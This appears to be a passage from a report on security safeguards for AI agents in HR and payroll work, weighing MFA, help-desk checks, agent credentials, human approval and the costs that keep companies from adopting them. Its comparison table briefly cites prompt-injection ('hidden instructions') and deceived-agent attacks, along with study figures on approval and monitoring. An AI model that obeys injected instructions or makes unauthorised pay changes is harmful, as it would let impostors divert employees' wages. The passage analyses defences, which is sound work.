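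Some products offer agents powers that a security specialist would withhold from people in the same job. Prince, in Okta's account of the payroll thefts that began with help-desk calls, reports the company's advice that first-line support staff should not be able to change employees' login factors, only issue a temporary access code after an identity check. Resolve offers an agent that resets MFA and enrols a new device. The agent verifies the requester first, but a mistake in that check would give an impostor the whole account. Okta sells login software that customers could use to follow its advice, but the advice is still good because an impostor who gets only a temporary code can't register a lasting second factor through the help desk.

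### What organisations report doing

The clearest evidence that organisations use safeguards comes from payroll offices. Washington State, North Carolina and several universities publish procedures that include waiting periods, contact with the employee or payment by cheque while they verify a new account. These procedures are rules for staff, and they don't show how often staff follow them. Public employers are more likely to publish such rules, so private companies may do less.

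The payroll attacks on universities are weak evidence of how common phishing-resistant MFA is among employers. They show only that some accounts lacked even ordinary MFA, and the victims of successful attacks are a poor sample of employers in general. Surveys can also mislead, because a company that gives security keys to its administrators and sends text-message codes to everyone else could truthfully answer that it uses phishing-resistant MFA. A better question would be what share of employees can still log in without it, including through the help desk.

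The Clorox suit shows the same problem with help-desk identity checks. Clorox says it had a procedure but its contractor reset passwords without following it. If that is right, Clorox would still have answered "yes" in a survey asking whether it had one. Test calls by people posing as employees would be much better evidence than managers' answers.

NIST reports that it has "quickly become a common pattern" for people to give agents their personal and company logins. Teams also give agents permanent keys, because this is often the fastest way to get a trial working, and leave those keys unprotected in settings files and logs. NIST has no product to sell, so it is more neutral than a vendor, but it bases these remarks on public comments and conversations with interested organisations, and gives no percentages. People who comment on a paper about agent identity probably worry more about the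 subject than most companies do.

Companies also seem to have incomplete lists of their agents, because employees connect their own AI assistants. Descope adds that companies rarely have a built-in way to cut off a misbehaving agent quickly. It gives no figure for this and sells tools for managing agents' access, so the claim needs independent support. A company can check its own controls by timing how long its staff take to find and disable a test agent.

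The best figures on human approval come from Anthropic and cover how programmers answer approval prompts. They don't measure how many companies require approval before an agent changes someone's pay.

The table lists this evidence beside the results of the experiments and incidents. "Use" includes product defaults and written procedures, which are weaker evidence than a count of companies that use a safeguard.

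| Safeguard | Attack it stops | Evidence that it works | Evidence of use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant MFA | fake login pages | a fake page can't reuse the proof | Microsoft found hijacked university accounts with no MFA at all | devices and more account recoveries |
| Recovery codes or repeated identity proofing | impostors asking for resets | an impostor can't look up a printed code | NIST's rules for US government services require them | delays for locked-out employees |
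| Permission checks in the receiving system | deceived agents and confused deputies | the system rejects a forbidden call whatever the agent believes | Workday checks each call; common developer toolkits don't check the values by default | writing rules and keeping records accurate |
| Own identity and short-lived credentials for each agent | reuse of stolen tokens | a copied token soon stops working | Workday gives each agent an account; NIST calls credential sharing common | replacing old keys and connections |
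| Limits on agents that read outside text | hidden instructions | no attack succeeded in 720 runs with APPA | ServiceNow customers must separate agents themselves | fewer completed tasks, 70.8% against 90.0% in those runs |
| Hidden salary fields | disclosure of pay | a model can't repeat a figure it never received | Workday applies the requester's permissions | upkeep, and finding copies in shared files |
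| Human approval | harmful changes that the approver can recognise | volunteers still approved 24.2% to 55.0% of bad requests in one study | optional in ServiceNow's service desk agent | staff time and approval by habit |
| Payroll holds and calls to a known number | payroll diversion | asking the employee exposed a false request in Maryland | written procedures at several public employers | late wages for some employees |
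| Logs the agent can't edit | none directly, but staff find and undo changes sooner | a monitor with full records detected 69 of 80 violations | Sotiropoulos lists audit features in Workday and Copilot Studio | storage and time to read them |

A company that can adopt only some of these safeguards should start with the permission checks and the payroll procedure. Both work even when an agent has been deceived, and neither requires the company to replace its whole login system.

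### Why known safeguards go unused

When organisations leave out safeguards, the usual reason is probably pressure to get agents working. NIST says early projects put new features and immediate value ahead of security, because managers want to show a return on their investment. A permanent key saves effort immediately, while the harm from a stolen one may never occur or may fall on another department.

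Safeguards also have upfront costs. If a security key costs $30 and each employee needs two, equipping 5,000 people costs $300,000, while equipping only the 100 who administer accounts and payroll costs $6,000. The cheaper plan protects the most powerful logins, but an attacker could still use a fake login page to steal other employees' pay. Passkeys stored on employees' existing phones would avoid most of the hardware cost, though employees who lose their phones may need to recover their accounts.

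The fear of locking people out is reasonable. Even a fairly accurate check stops far more honest people than thieves, and the honest people complain to the help desk's managers. Long delays are also hard to defend. The Social Security Administration's old 30-day hold could have left a pensioner without the right payment for a month.

When a company outsources its help desk, the contractor may bear the cost of identity checks while the client bears most of the damage from resetting an account for the wrong person. For example, if a contractor earns $10 per call and pays its staff $30 an hour, a five-minute identity check costs it $2.50, a quarter of its fee. Clorox and Cognizant are still arguing in court about who was responsible for what. A client can reduce the problem by paying separately for identity checks, making test calls, and letting only its own staff reset administrators' accounts.

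With an agent, even more parties may assume that somebody else is responsible, and Sure lists business owners, platform teams, model providers, application owners, users, and governance, security and risk staff. For a payroll agent, HR might decide what it does, IT might run it and a supplier might update it, without any of them checking whether it still needs access to bank details. Sure gives no data on how common this is, but the forgotten Paradox.ai test account shows that such neglect can last for years. The government agencies advise companies to state in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

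Even a company that has clearly assigned responsibility and has enough money may find the tools inadequate. The agencies acknowledge that security products for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature. They also warn that an agent's logs can be huge, repetitive and hard to interpret, so a company may pay to store records that its staff can't use. NIST notes that many organisations still don't limit access to when it is needed, even for human users. A company that doesn't know which access groups an employee should belong to can't easily work out what an agent acting for that employee should be allowed to do.

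More guidance won't help much where the unsafe method is quicker. NIST makes this point about consumers, whom it expects to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy. The same applies to office staff. If the person building an HR agent can get a limited, short-lived token with one click, pasting in a permanent key no longer saves time.
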